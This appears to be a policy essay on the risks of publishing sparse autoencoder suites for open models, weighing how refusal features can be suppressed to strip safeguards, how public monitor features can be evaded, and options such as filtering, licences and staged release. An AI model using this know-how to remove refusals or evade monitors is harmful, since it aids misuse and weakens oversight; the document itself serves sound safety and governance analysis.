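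There appears to be no comparable measurement for models released in 2026. The stakes have probably risen since the study, because open models have become more capable and, according to the Financial Times, have historically caught up with the leading closed models within six to twelve months. The most common altered models are still small enough to run on a good laptop. In 10a Labs' data, 41% had 3 to 8 billion parameters. But people no longer need their own hardware to use a large one. The trade publication SC Media reports that a company now sells browser access to altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3, a 2026 release from Z.AI. The company presents the service as a tool for defenders but does not yet have robust identity checks.

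A more capable model increases $s$ and $d$ in the formula for marginal risk. This makes any given increase in access more harmful, but we can't infer from it how much access a published feature adds. The safety gap is the total effect of losing the safeguards by any method, and a published SAE suite contributes only the part that would not have happened without it.

### What a published feature could still add

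SAE suites probably add very little to what is already possible with today's open models, so premise 4 is probably false in this case. Existing methods can bring compliance with harmful requests close to its maximum, and at least one of them does little damage to the model's other abilities. A method based on published features would have little room to improve on this. It would also take more work, because the user would have to search a large dictionary for features that control refusal and test them, when an altered copy of the same model may already be available to download.

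A published suite could in theory help someone alter a new model before anyone else had, but that advantage would not last long. The maker of the automated tool told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The newspaper's ten-minute test makes his claim plausible.

The people most likely to cause serious harm depend least on convenient tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out highly motivated malicious actors as a concern, and they could have retrained a model to remove its safeguards before these tools existed. Convenience matters more for people with a passing interest and little skill, but most of them would download a model that someone else has already modified rather than work with features themselves.

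This conclusion is uncertain because the supervisor of the refusal-direction work reasoned in much the same way and underestimated demand. Other people wrote software that let anyone use the research result with little effort. Somebody could do the same with published features, and would have a reason to if features offered something that current methods lack. The most likely reason would be that developers had found safeguards that current methods fail to remove. Then $p_0$ would be low, no altered copies would be in circulation, and a feature that still controlled refusal could add a great deal. The marginal risk of publishing features could therefore rise as other safeguards improve.

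Small additions can also build up. Tse and colleagues warn that successive releases of open models may each look acceptable but together increase risk substantially, and the same is true of tools. Suppose ten successive tools each raise the share of misusers who obtain an unrestricted model by four percentage points, from 50% to 90% in all. Anyone who compared each tool only with the one before would see a small change each time and miss the total rise of 40 points. A fair assessment of published features should therefore use an earlier baseline as well as the present one. SAE suites would contribute to such a total only if people used them to remove safeguards.

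## Arguments for and against publishing the tools

Premise 5 is that restricting publication would prevent more harm than it costs. If SAE suites add almost nothing to what misusers can already do, restricting them prevents almost no harm today, and the premise is false for them even if restriction is cheap. But other kinds of publication may add more, and so may suites for future models with stronger safeguards. One way to write the value of a publication is

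$$V = D + B - \Delta H$$

where $\Delta H$ is the harm it adds through misuse, $D$ is the harm it helps defenders prevent, and $B$ stands for all other benefits, such as scientific progress. Premise 5 is true of a publication if $V$ is negative.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare $\Delta H$ with $D$ for AI research in general. They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately leave out $B$, so publishing could be the better choice even where they are right.

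### The case for caution

Knowledge about defences can help attackers, to a degree that depends on what Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability, the ease of turning defensive knowledge into offensive knowledge or the reverse. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium has very low transferability because it doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Knowledge of refusal features has high transferability because subtracting the same direction that strengthens refusal when added can weaken it. Barez and colleagues classify attacks that use interpretability methods as a current risk.

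Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the arguments that someone else would soon publish the same result or that it adds little to the existing literature. This is another reason not to judge each SAE suite only by what it adds. But a new rule on publication would do little to protect ordinary refusal training, because it can't undo the publication of the refusal-direction approach or recall thousands of altered models. It could help a great deal in protecting a new type of safeguard that nobody has yet learned to remove.

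Publication is also permanent. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) point out in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that people may have saved a copy or may remember the method. Hobbhahn and Chan also expect a few findings to have most of the impact. A researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm has therefore learned little about whether publishing a major one is safe.

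A simple calculation shows when this is a reason to wait. Suppose a suite would bring benefits worth $b$ a year, and there is a probability $q$ that it is dangerous and would cause total harm $h$. Publishing now brings $2b - qh$ over two years. If a year's delay would reveal whether the suite is dangerous, then waiting, and publishing only if it is safe, brings $(1-q)b$. Waiting is better if

$$qh > (1+q)b$$

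With $q = 5\%$, the harm would have to be more than 21 times the yearly benefit. If the researchers learn nothing during the year and publish anyway, they lose $b$ without improving safety. The case for delay therefore depends on having something to find out in the meantime. For an SAE suite, an obvious question is whether suppressing its safety-related features weakens refusal. The developer could test this privately before release, probably with much less computing power than training the autoencoders took.

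Barez and colleagues also warn that a monitor whose features are public is easier to evade, because people can word harmful requests so that those features stay inactive. This affects companies that monitor a model on their own servers. They can reduce the risk by combining several independent kinds of safeguard, testing them on the assumption that attackers know exactly how they work, and keeping their own probes private.

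Hobbhahn and Chan call a related problem "leaking the alignment test set". If developers know which detectors outsiders will use, they can train a model until it no longer triggers them, without fixing the fault. Barez and colleagues add that sufficiently capable models might learn to represent information in ways that published tools can't read. Both problems are reasons to keep some tests unpublished, but weaker reasons to withhold whole suites of tools, which have many uses besides testing.

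### The case for openness

The Qwen Team describes Qwen-Scope as an open foundation for community research, and outsiders have since examined how well it works. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much of the variation in a model's activations that several public suites of sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. Several of Google's autoencoders for the smallest Gemma 2 model scored between 0.12 and 0.24. One Qwen-Scope autoencoder for Qwen3-8B scored 1.02 when the test included every activation.

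That result is partly an artefact, because the Qwen Team left extremely large activations out of the training data. These activations occur mostly at the first token of a text. The team did not specify the cutoff, so outsiders can't reproduce the exclusion exactly. Anyone building a monitor from these features needs to know about the exclusion, because readings at the first token may be unreliable. Without the published files, users would have had to rely on the developer's own account of the suite's quality.

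Publication makes such checks possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does them. In a pilot study of ten papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is weak evidence that checks are rare, because only two of the papers were about interpretability, Navaie classified all ten alone, and a paper can't cite replications done after it was published.

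Open models often make replication possible, and some replications do happen. Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's work on the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, but other researchers reproduced the finding in open Llama and Qwen models. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* announced that anyone could browse the resulting features and, for the Llama model, steer with them. This lets students and academics outside large AI companies study misalignment, but the same page also gives misusers features that make a model behave badly.

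Publishing the tools also saves other researchers the cost of training their own. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the report on Google DeepMind's suite of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, notes that the cost and difficulty of training autoencoders limit what interpretability researchers can attempt. The suite's main release contains more than 400 autoencoders, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. If every research group had to repeat that work, most would not study these features at all.

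Hobbhahn and Chan also mention that people who know they will publish put more effort into explaining their findings and making sure they are robust, a benefit that would exist even if nobody checked the work.

### The 2023 debate

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote mainly about a different danger, that interpretability research might improve AI capabilities faster than alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They knew of two papers on building better models, both motivated mainly by Anthropic's work on induction heads, components that help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text. A commenter on a later post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, named a model design called H3 as one of the reasons for the 2023 discussion, but added that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

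Hobbhahn and Chan recommended differential publishing. Researchers would at first show findings with high potential for capabilities only to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. The researchers they consulted disagreed about how much caution was needed:

- Neel Nanda opposed secrecy because he thought that progress in interpretability was crucial. In his view, most research that would directly cause harm if published is not worth doing in the first place.
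- Stephen Casper also thought it often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish.
- Nate Soares said that if he could coordinate everyone, he would have a large research community share its findings internally and keep them from the rest of the world.

The replies to the post were evenly divided. One commenter thought publishing was clearly right, because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities. Another argued that understanding a network helps people align it about as much as it helps them improve it, so nobody could tell in advance which insights were safe to share. James Payor favoured sharing insights only with trusted groups. When someone asked how this would work across organisations, he said he mostly meant keeping findings within a single research group.

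The most useful reply for judging SAE suites quotes a writer called 1a3orn, who argues that the harm from secrecy depends on how interpretability advances. A small group could find one great insight in private, but secrecy would greatly hinder progress that depends on thousands of people using software, complaining about it and gradually improving it. SAE suites are much closer to the software case.

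For safeguard removal, Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking of publication risks is roughly reversed. They considered basic insights the most dangerous to publish, since these could lead to better models, and detection methods such as probing less dangerous. But a theory of how models pack many concepts into one activation is little help in removing refusal, while a refusal detector gives attackers a direction to try. A laboratory following their advice might publish the detector and hold back the theory. Nanda's and Casper's advice is also limited here, because research on refusal can be well worth doing for defence even if some of its details would help attackers.

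### Can researchers withhold analyses and defend openness?

Barez and colleagues discuss misuse directly. Their examples of dual use include refusal mechanisms, monitoring features, and methods for editing a model's knowledge, which can insert a falsehood as readily as correct an error. They compare interpretability with red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses and may inform real attackers by doing so.

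Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers weigh the potential harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and withhold them when the harm warrants it. They also recommend that researchers who find out how a deployed model fails work with its developer to fix the problem before releasing the details. They still see dual use as a challenge for responsible deployment and evaluation, and not as "a justification for restricting interpretability research itself". They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defence, and that openness allows scrutiny, replication and the discovery of hidden failures.

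A researcher can withhold one analysis and still oppose rules that would close off the subject, so the two positions are compatible if the first is about particular documents and the second about the field. But the reasons for openness also apply to the documents that Barez and colleagues would withhold. Errors in an analysis of a safety-critical behaviour are especially dangerous, because people may rely on a safeguard that doesn't work. Elsewhere in the survey, they imagine a team that examines 1,000 features, finds none that contributes to deception and wrongly declares the model safer. If that team withheld its analysis, outsiders would have little chance of finding the mistake. Barez and colleagues also don't specify how much harm would warrant withholding, or who should decide.

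One workable policy is to publish the evidence for a claim but withhold the details needed to exploit it. For example, a paper can report how much suppressing some of a model's features weakens refusal without listing those features. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of how researchers assign roles to parts of a model, follows a similar policy. It acknowledges that its methods could help people target a model's weaknesses, and reports aggregate results on simple tasks instead of releasing harmful prompts or a deployment method. Readers can then assess the reasoning but can't repeat every step, so some of the value of replication is lost.

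Navaie proposes to recover part of that value by giving the sensitive material to vetted replicators, or by announcing its existence at once and releasing it later. Under his procedure for deciding whether to restrict material, a committee with at least one outside expert would have to state who could misuse it and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the harm, what level of access to allow, and when to reconsider. Any missing item would be a reason to reject the restriction. A public log would record the decision, and anyone could challenge it before a committee with at least half new members. Unlike Barez and colleagues' general advice, this procedure puts the burden of proof on those who want to withhold the material. However, it could be slow for a small research group, and an attacker might learn something from the log.

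### The comparison with computer security

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. OpenAI borrowed this idea in 2019, when it delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 and called the delay an experiment in responsible disclosure. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily have done the same.

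Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosure often works for software. Makers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to abandon the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

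Open-weight models are harder to protect than either:

| | Software flaw | Weakness in a closed model | Weakness in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can do | Write a patch | Retrain the model or add a filter | Improve the next release |
| How the fix reaches users | Automatic updates | Immediately, through the company's servers | Users choose whether to download it |
| Who runs the flawed copy | Often the potential victim | The company | Possibly the misuser |

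The comparison fails mainly because of the last row. The owner of a vulnerable computer wants the patch because the flaw lets other people attack him. Someone who wants an open model's help with a crime benefits from the weakness, so he will keep the old copy even if a perfect patch is free.

Telling the developer is still worthwhile. Companies that host the model for customers can install a new version, and the developer can strengthen the safeguards in its next model. People also have less reason to use old copies as better models appear, though a model that can already help with a serious crime can still do so. But delaying publication by a few weeks, which protects most users of ordinary software, doesn't change any copy of an open model that has already been released. The best time to coordinate is before the developer releases the weights, when outside researchers could examine the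 model in confidence and the developer could still fix what they find or decide not to release it.

### Four kinds of publication

Who benefits from a publication depends partly on skill. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use knowledge but not to discover it. A scientific insight is most useful to experts who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps people with less expertise, and a trained network helps those who lack the money to train one.

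An SAE suite might seem to have a large Goldilocks zone, because training one is expensive. However, anyone with the skill to misuse a suite could probably calculate a refusal direction without one. For ordinary refusal training, the zone is therefore nearly empty. The balance is different for other kinds of publication:

| Publication | Main benefit | What it adds for misusers | Does restriction prevent more harm than it costs? |
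|---|---|---|---|
| A general method | Anyone can apply, check and improve it on many models | Little until someone adapts it to a model | Almost never |
| An SAE suite | Saves researchers the cost of training | Very little at present | Probably not |
| Labels for safety features | Help people build and criticise monitors | A shorter search, and more if they include tested effects on refusal | Usually not, except for some tested effects |
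| A finished removal tool | Saves time in safety testing | Lets people with little skill remove safeguards | Probably |

Restricting a general method, such as a way to train autoencoders, would hold back the whole field. But a method can become a tool once other people write software for it, as the refusal-direction approach did. Researchers who publish a method for removing safeguards should therefore include the software others are likely to write when they estimate $\Delta H$. A method for reading activations is much less concerning.

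A restriction on SAE suites would also have to cover everyone with enough computing power to train one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a separate suite, trained on a public dataset, for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. This suite covers the chat versions of the models, whereas Qwen-Scope covers the base versions of Qwen3, so the new suite could be more useful for studying refusal, and perhaps for weakening it. The Qwen Team would not have prevented this release by keeping Qwen-Scope private.

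Labels make safety features easier to find. If they narrow a dictionary of 65,536 features to 50 candidates, the search is about 1,300 times shorter. But language models can produce labels automatically, so withholding them may only delay others. Goodfire removed toxic features from its autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B before publishing it, and kept the labels for the remaining features in a separate online service. Neuronpedia later added automatically generated labels for the published autoencoder, and it lets anyone download its data.

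Removing features is a stronger restriction than withholding their labels, but it also deprives users of a possible toxicity detector. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features from this autoencoder and about 30% from one for a smaller Llama model. These figures include features that never become active, so they don't show how many were harmful. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime. McGrath and colleagues did not think that open autoencoders for the leading open models of the time meaningfully affected risks such as biological weapons, so the removal could have prevented only lesser harms.

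The risk of publishing a feature's label depends on what the label describes. A label like "responds to threats" helps people build a monitor, but the feature may have no effect on refusal. "Suppressing this feature stops the model refusing" is a test result, and it saves a misuser most of the remaining work. Publishing such a result adds little risk when people can already remove the model's refusals easily. If the model's safeguard still works, researchers should report the overall effect and give the list of features only to the developer and vetted replicators.

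Using a finished removal tool takes hardly any skill, so its Goldilocks zone includes people who could not make use of a research paper. The tool adds little to scientific knowledge if the paper already explains the finding. Safety researchers need altered models to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, but colleagues can share a tool with them privately. Because similar tools are already public, withholding another one for ordinary refusal training would prevent little harm, but it would also sacrifice very little benefit. If a new tool could defeat a safeguard that resisted all the others, $\Delta H$ could be large, and the case for keeping it private would be much stronger.

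## Restricting access to tools and altered models

Keeping a tool private or attaching conditions to it prevents harm only if this stops somebody. A restriction stops misusers who would have used the tool, who can't or won't ignore the restriction, and who have no good substitute. The share of misusers stopped is therefore roughly

$$r = u\,c\,(1-a)$$

where $u$ is the share who would have used the tool, $c$ is the share of those whom the restriction keeps from using it, and $a$ is the share of the people kept away who get the same result by other means.

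Suppose a notice deters a quarter of the misusers who would have used an SAE suite, so $c = 0.25$. For a model with ordinary refusal training, other methods are easier, so $u$ might be 0.02 and $a$ 0.95. The notice would then stop one misuser in 4,000. If the suite contained the only well-known way around a new safeguard, with $u = 0.8$ and $a = 0.1$, the same notice would stop 18% of misusers. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the value of a restriction depends on the alternatives. The formula also applies to rules about altered models.

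### Qwen-Scope's usage notice

The Qwen Team ends its report on Qwen-Scope with a statement on social impact. The team acknowledges that interpretability research does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse. It prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", or to produce and spread harmful content that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values", such as pornographic or violent material. Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses authorisation and bears the legal liability, and the project's owner has the final say on what the statement means.

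Copies of the Qwen Team's model cards on the code-hosting site GitCode include the prohibitions under the heading "Caution" but omit the acknowledgement about safeguards. Someone who downloads the files without reading the report therefore won't see the reason for the prohibitions.

The first prohibition is hard to reconcile with what the team recommends. The report presents Qwen-Scope as a set of development tools, and its first example of steering suppresses a Chinese-language feature to keep an answer in English. A company that did this in a customer service chatbot would be changing the model's behavior for a purpose other than scientific research. In its announcement of Qwen-Scope, Alibaba Cloud also advertises "targeted control over inference outcomes" and invites people to share innovative uses.

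The training applications go further, because they change the model permanently. In one, the Qwen Team penalised language features during training whenever they became too active in text that should have been in another language. The table shows how often answers slipped into the wrong language after ordinary training and after training with the penalty, using the larger of two datasets:

| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary training | With the feature penalty |
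|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43% | 0.07% |

Scores on general ability tests changed by less than three points. The team also amplified repetition features to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning. All three models trained this way got stuck repeating themselves much less often than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

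Businesses would want both improvements in their products. Read literally, the notice would forbid them to use Qwen-Scope for either, so Alibaba presumably means something narrower, such as interference that makes a model harmful. It is also unclear whether the exception for scientific research covers harmful content. If it doesn't, a safety researcher who used Qwen-Scope to write and publish harmful test prompts could be breaking the rules, even though the Qwen Team itself used features to generate harmful requests for safety training.

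Organizations with a reputation to protect or a legal department, such as universities and established companies, are the most likely to obey the notice. Few of them want to remove a model's refusals for harmful purposes, and the vague wording may discourage some from legitimate work. The notice probably allows a monitor that only reads features, since it doesn't interfere with the model. An anonymous user who steers a model on his own computer has little reason to comply, because Alibaba can't see what he does. Someone who removes refusals without Qwen-Scope isn't using the release that the notice covers.

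### The licence behind the notice

A notice on a web page has more force if it is part of a licence. In the metadata for one Qwen-Scope repository, the Qwen Team lists the licence as "other", names it "qwen" and links to a separate file. Alibaba Cloud wrote the similarly named *Qwen License Agreement* (2024) for an earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B, so the terms for Qwen-Scope may differ.

The 2024 agreement is permissive and lets people use, copy, distribute and modify the materials. Companies whose products have more than 100 million monthly users need a separate licence, and developers who use the materials to improve a model that they distribute must credit Qwen. Users must also obey applicable laws and export controls. The agreement neither bans interfering with a model's capabilities nor lists forbidden content.

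If Qwen-Scope's licence has the same terms, the notice is much stricter than the licence, and a court might have to decide which applies. The agreement allows Alibaba Cloud to end the rights of someone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the files, whereas authorisation under the notice ends automatically. Either approach helps only if Alibaba knows who broke the rules. The agreement also applies Chinese law and sends disputes to the courts of Hangzhou, so suing an individual abroad would be slow and expensive compared with the harm that one lawsuit could prevent.

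Licences can still help when a violation is public. If a company sold a product that violated the terms, Alibaba could identify the company and demand that it stop. A hosting site could also use a clear violation as grounds for removing files. But the GitCode copies are in a collection of Hugging Face mirrors, so deleting the originals would not delete every copy.

### The terms of other releases

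Google DeepMind attached fewer conditions to tools that are probably more useful for studying refusal. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a suite of these tools for every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Besides sparse autoencoders, the suite contains transcoders, which describe how a part of the model turns its input into its output. To make the suite, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

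According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every autoencoder for a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat version. Google DeepMind says researchers can use these chat tools to study refusal mechanisms and jailbreaks, among other behaviours. The announcement also shows a feature that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. A bank could use such a feature to detect fraud, and Google DeepMind evidently did not consider the topic a reason to hide the feature.

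The landing page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* gives the licence as CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone use and adapt the files, even commercially, if they credit the source. The page for one part of the suite, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, explains how to choose an autoencoder but lists no forbidden uses or withheld features. The model has stricter terms than the tools, because Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* forbid the uses listed in a separate Prohibited Use Policy. Anyone who steers a Gemma model is also using Gemma, so steering it for a forbidden purpose would presumably break the model's terms even if the tools' licence allowed it.

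Goodfire removed toxic features from its autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, but offers them to safety researchers on request. It also requires users to accept Meta's licence for the model. Smaller releases tend to have fewer restrictions. The page for *REINS-SAE* describes the autoencoders as research artefacts and warns against treating them as a general safety system, but they are available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

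| Release | What is public | What is withheld | What is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Scope | Autoencoders for every layer of seven models | The text used for training, but no features according to the model cards | Non-scientific interference with models, and harmful content |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Autoencoders and transcoders for base and chat versions of Gemma 3 | No features listed | Use without credit, with further limits on Gemma itself |
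| Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B | One autoencoder for layer 50 | Toxic features, available to safety researchers on request | Uses that Meta's licence forbids |
| REINS-SAE | Autoencoders for two Qwen base models | No features listed | No specific harmful uses listed |

The strictness of the terms doesn't match the likely risk. Gemma Scope 2 covers chat models, whose refusals someone misusing the tools would want to remove, while most of Qwen-Scope covers base models. Qwen-Scope's focus on base models offers little protection, however. The Qwen Team advises on its model cards that autoencoders trained on a base model are usually reasonable for studying later versions of that model, and its demonstration program pairs a base model's autoencoder with the corresponding chat model.

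### Removing harmful features

Leaving features out of a release could stop people who would ignore a notice. McGrath writes in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that Goodfire removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material, and malicious behaviours before releasing Ember, its service for steering models. These categories are based on a feature's subject or associated behaviour, not its effect on refusal.

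A feature's subject is a poor guide to what happens when someone suppresses it. Filtering features by subject could remove a hospital's toxicity detector but leave a feature that makes the model apologise and decline requests, because that feature looks harmless.

McGrath and colleagues explain that the harmful features Goodfire removed reflect parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of real chatbot conversations on which the company trained its autoencoders. Features learned from such conversations could be particularly useful for building a monitor, since they respond to what people actually write to chatbots.

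A better filter would remove a feature only if suppressing it measurably weakened refusal. Testing every feature would take a lot of computation. One of Qwen-Scope's sets for Qwen3.5-27B has 64 autoencoders with 81,920 features each, or about 5.2 million in total, so testing each feature on 100 prompts would require 524 million answers. If the developer first narrowed the search to 50 candidates per autoencoder, it would need 320,000 answers, which a large company could easily produce. Testing features one at a time could miss those that affect refusal only in combination, so the developer would also have to test groups of them.

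Even a well-chosen filter removes features only from the released autoencoder. The language model still computes the same activations, and anyone can train another autoencoder on them. Goodfire filtered its autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, but *Llama Scope* (2024) offers 256 others for that model. Unless these also lack the features Goodfire removed, people can still find those features there.

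They could also train their own sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (Kroonen, 2026) reports training one on about 50 million tokens of public text in roughly four hours on a single consumer graphics card. It covers only one component of one layer, far less than a suite does. Alibaba Cloud trained its autoencoders on 500 million tokens, so Kroonen's may be much less reliable. Repeating the four-hour run for one component in each of the model's 32 layers would still take only about five days. Filtering would therefore mainly stop people who rely on ready-made features, at least for models small enough to run on such a card.

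Filtering is much more useful before release than afterwards. If a developer publishes a complete suite and later removes some features, anyone who kept the first version can compare the two and find out which features the developer considers dangerous.

### Publishing detectors without decoders

A developer could try to publish features that people can read but not easily use for steering. Detection requires only the encoder and its offsets, so the developer could withhold the decoder, which people normally use for steering. This would also save space, because the encoder and decoder for Qwen3.5-27B together contain about 839 million numbers per layer, or nearly 54 billion over 64 layers, twice the size of the language model.

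Releasing only the encoder would give weak protection, because the encoder direction can still be used to steer the model, though it may work less well. Someone with the model can also collect activations and use them to estimate the missing decoder. The restriction would also make it harder for researchers to check whether a feature affects the model's behaviour or only correlates with it, which is an important check for anyone deciding whether to trust a monitor.

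### Access on request and hosted tools

Goodfire's offer to share the removed features with safety researchers avoids some of the drawbacks of filtering. McGrath writes that the company evaluates these requests carefully. Requiring people to request access can stop those who have no plausible research purpose or don't want to give their names. It can also slow down legitimate researchers who lack a well-known employer, including students and people in countries where the company has few contacts.

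The protection also weakens as more people receive the files. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had shared them publicly. A feature list is much smaller than a model, so it is even easier to share.

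A company can avoid handing over files by running the tool on its own servers. McGrath describes how Goodfire filtered what users sent to its Ember service and what the models answered. These filters were important because users could change a model's behaviour without knowing anything about sparse autoencoders. McGrath and colleagues describe a function that automatically finds features that bring out a desired behaviour and sets their strengths.

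A company can also stop offering a hosted service. Goodfire announced in a February 2026 update to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that it had deprecated its demo and API for the autoencoders. Goodfire can close such a service if people abuse it, but it cannot disable an autoencoder that someone has already downloaded. Researchers who rely on a hosted service can also lose it halfway through a project for reasons unrelated to safety.

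Neuronpedia offers both hosted tools and downloads. In May 2026, visitors to its page for Qwen3.5-27B could browse Qwen-Scope's features and search their explanations, but could not search by running the model on their own text. The site has a separate steering page for supported models. For Goodfire's autoencoder, Neuronpedia also lets users find the features that respond most strongly to their own prompts.

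A public steering page makes experiments easier for people without programming skills or powerful computers, and the operator can see and filter what they do. Someone who wants to misuse a small open model can avoid that supervision by running the model themselves. Restrictions on hosted steering could matter more for the largest models, which few people can run themselves, but only if other companies don't sell unrestricted access to the same models. At least one company already sells browser access to altered versions of large open models.

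### What researchers state about safeguards

Scientific conferences can influence releases before publication. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has used a checklist to ask authors whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They can answer that the question doesn't apply because their work poses no such risk.

For most sparse autoencoders, that answer is easy to defend. But *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes dual-use risk as undemonstrated, and that statement doesn't show whether anyone tested the autoencoders. It could be true after an extensive search for features that control refusal, or after no search at all.

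The warning on the *REINS-SAE* page about the limits of its quality checks is more useful for defenders, because a company that reads it will know to test a feature before using it in a monitor. But the warning includes no estimate of misuse risk and wouldn't stop someone from misusing a feature.

On a more informative checklist, authors would state whether they suppressed safety-related features, how much refusal changed, and how this compared with existing methods. If suppression had no more effect than established methods, they could publish without special precautions. If it defeated a safeguard that other methods did not, they would have a reason to contact the model's developer before publishing. This checklist could stop an author from accidentally publishing something dangerous, but it would not affect people who release tools without submitting a paper.

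### Hosting altered models

Hosting sites have more influence over altered models than over a tool on someone's computer. Most people don't alter a model themselves, and a site can make a popular copy harder to find by removing it. Hugging Face also lets uploaders require people to log in and accept conditions before downloading, and optionally approve each request by hand. These controls may help a safety laboratory share an altered model with colleagues, but they don't limit access when the uploader wants everyone to have the model.

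A host could instead forbid models with their safeguards removed, but it would need a way to recognise them. Many are easy to spot from their names and descriptions, because their makers want people to find them. Once the host starts deleting models on this basis, makers can choose less obvious names. The host would then have to run the models and measure how often they refuse harmful requests.

Such a test would make many mistakes on a large site. Suppose it caught 95% of altered models and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. If 11,598 of 700,000 language models were altered, the count given in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the test would correctly flag about 11,000 models and wrongly flag almost 13,800, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. The host could have people check the flagged models before deleting anything, but this would take many hours of skilled work.

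The test would also have to treat base models differently, since they may answer harmful requests even if no one has removed a safeguard. Researchers use base models to study how training changes a model, and a rule against every model that complies with harmful requests would deprive them of much of this material. Restricting only altered chat models would avoid that problem, but people who want an unrestricted model could train a base model to follow instructions.

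Labels and lower search rankings are milder measures. A host could keep altered models available for security research but leave them out of recommendations and require users to log in. This would mainly affect curious people who come across an altered model by chance. People who know its name could still download it, and a determined criminal could use a false account or another site. A host should judge the measure by whether total use falls, since a drop in its own downloads could mean that people have moved elsewhere.

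### Provenance and staged release

To act consistently on altered models, a host needs to know which models they were made from. Recording this is called provenance tracking, and part of it already exists. The metadata for the Qwen Team's autoencoders includes a field for the base model, and people who upload altered language models can fill in the same kind of field. The record's accuracy depends on uploaders, who can leave the field blank or enter the wrong model.

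A host can check such claims by comparing the weights. Limited retraining usually leaves most of a model's weights close to their original values, so an altered copy is normally much more similar to its parent than to an unrelated model. Compressing a model or mixing it with others makes the comparison harder but not necessarily impossible. A match shows which model a copy came from but not whether its refusals still work, so the host would also have to test the copy's behaviour.

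The main benefit of recording which copies came from each altered model is that one investigation can cover many files. 10a Labs found that compressed copies greatly outnumber original altered models, so a host that deleted only the originals would leave most of the files in place. With these records, it could label or remove an original and all its copies. Developers could also use the records to see how quickly people alter a new model and which versions they keep using after a safer one appears. None of this would stop someone from running a copy already on their computer.

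Staged release tries to prevent the problem earlier. For a new model and an SAE suite, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Test privately whether features in the suite can weaken the model's safeguards.
2. Let outside researchers repeat the tests on the developer's servers.
3. Give the files to a small group of researchers who need to change the model or the tools.
4. Publish the weights and the suite if the tests do not reveal a serious new risk.

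The developer can reverse the first two stages by closing access to its servers. The third is partly reversible at best, since a recipient may leak the files, and the fourth is permanent. The order of the releases also matters, because if the developer publishes the weights first, people can start removing refusals with existing methods while researchers are still testing the suite. Holding back the suite then does little to protect the model's safeguards, though it may still protect one that only the suite's features could defeat.

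Staged release could stop even capable misusers early on, because they wouldn't have the weights, and this is a major advantage over a usage notice. But staged release works only if the developer is willing to change its plans when a test goes badly. A company that has already announced a release date may treat the stages as a formality. Independent testers would have more influence if the developer stated beforehand which results would delay publication.

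### European rules on people who modify models

Lawmakers can impose duties on people who modify models as well as on the original developers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, among other duties, and requires providers of the most capable models to manage their risks as well. According to European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm.

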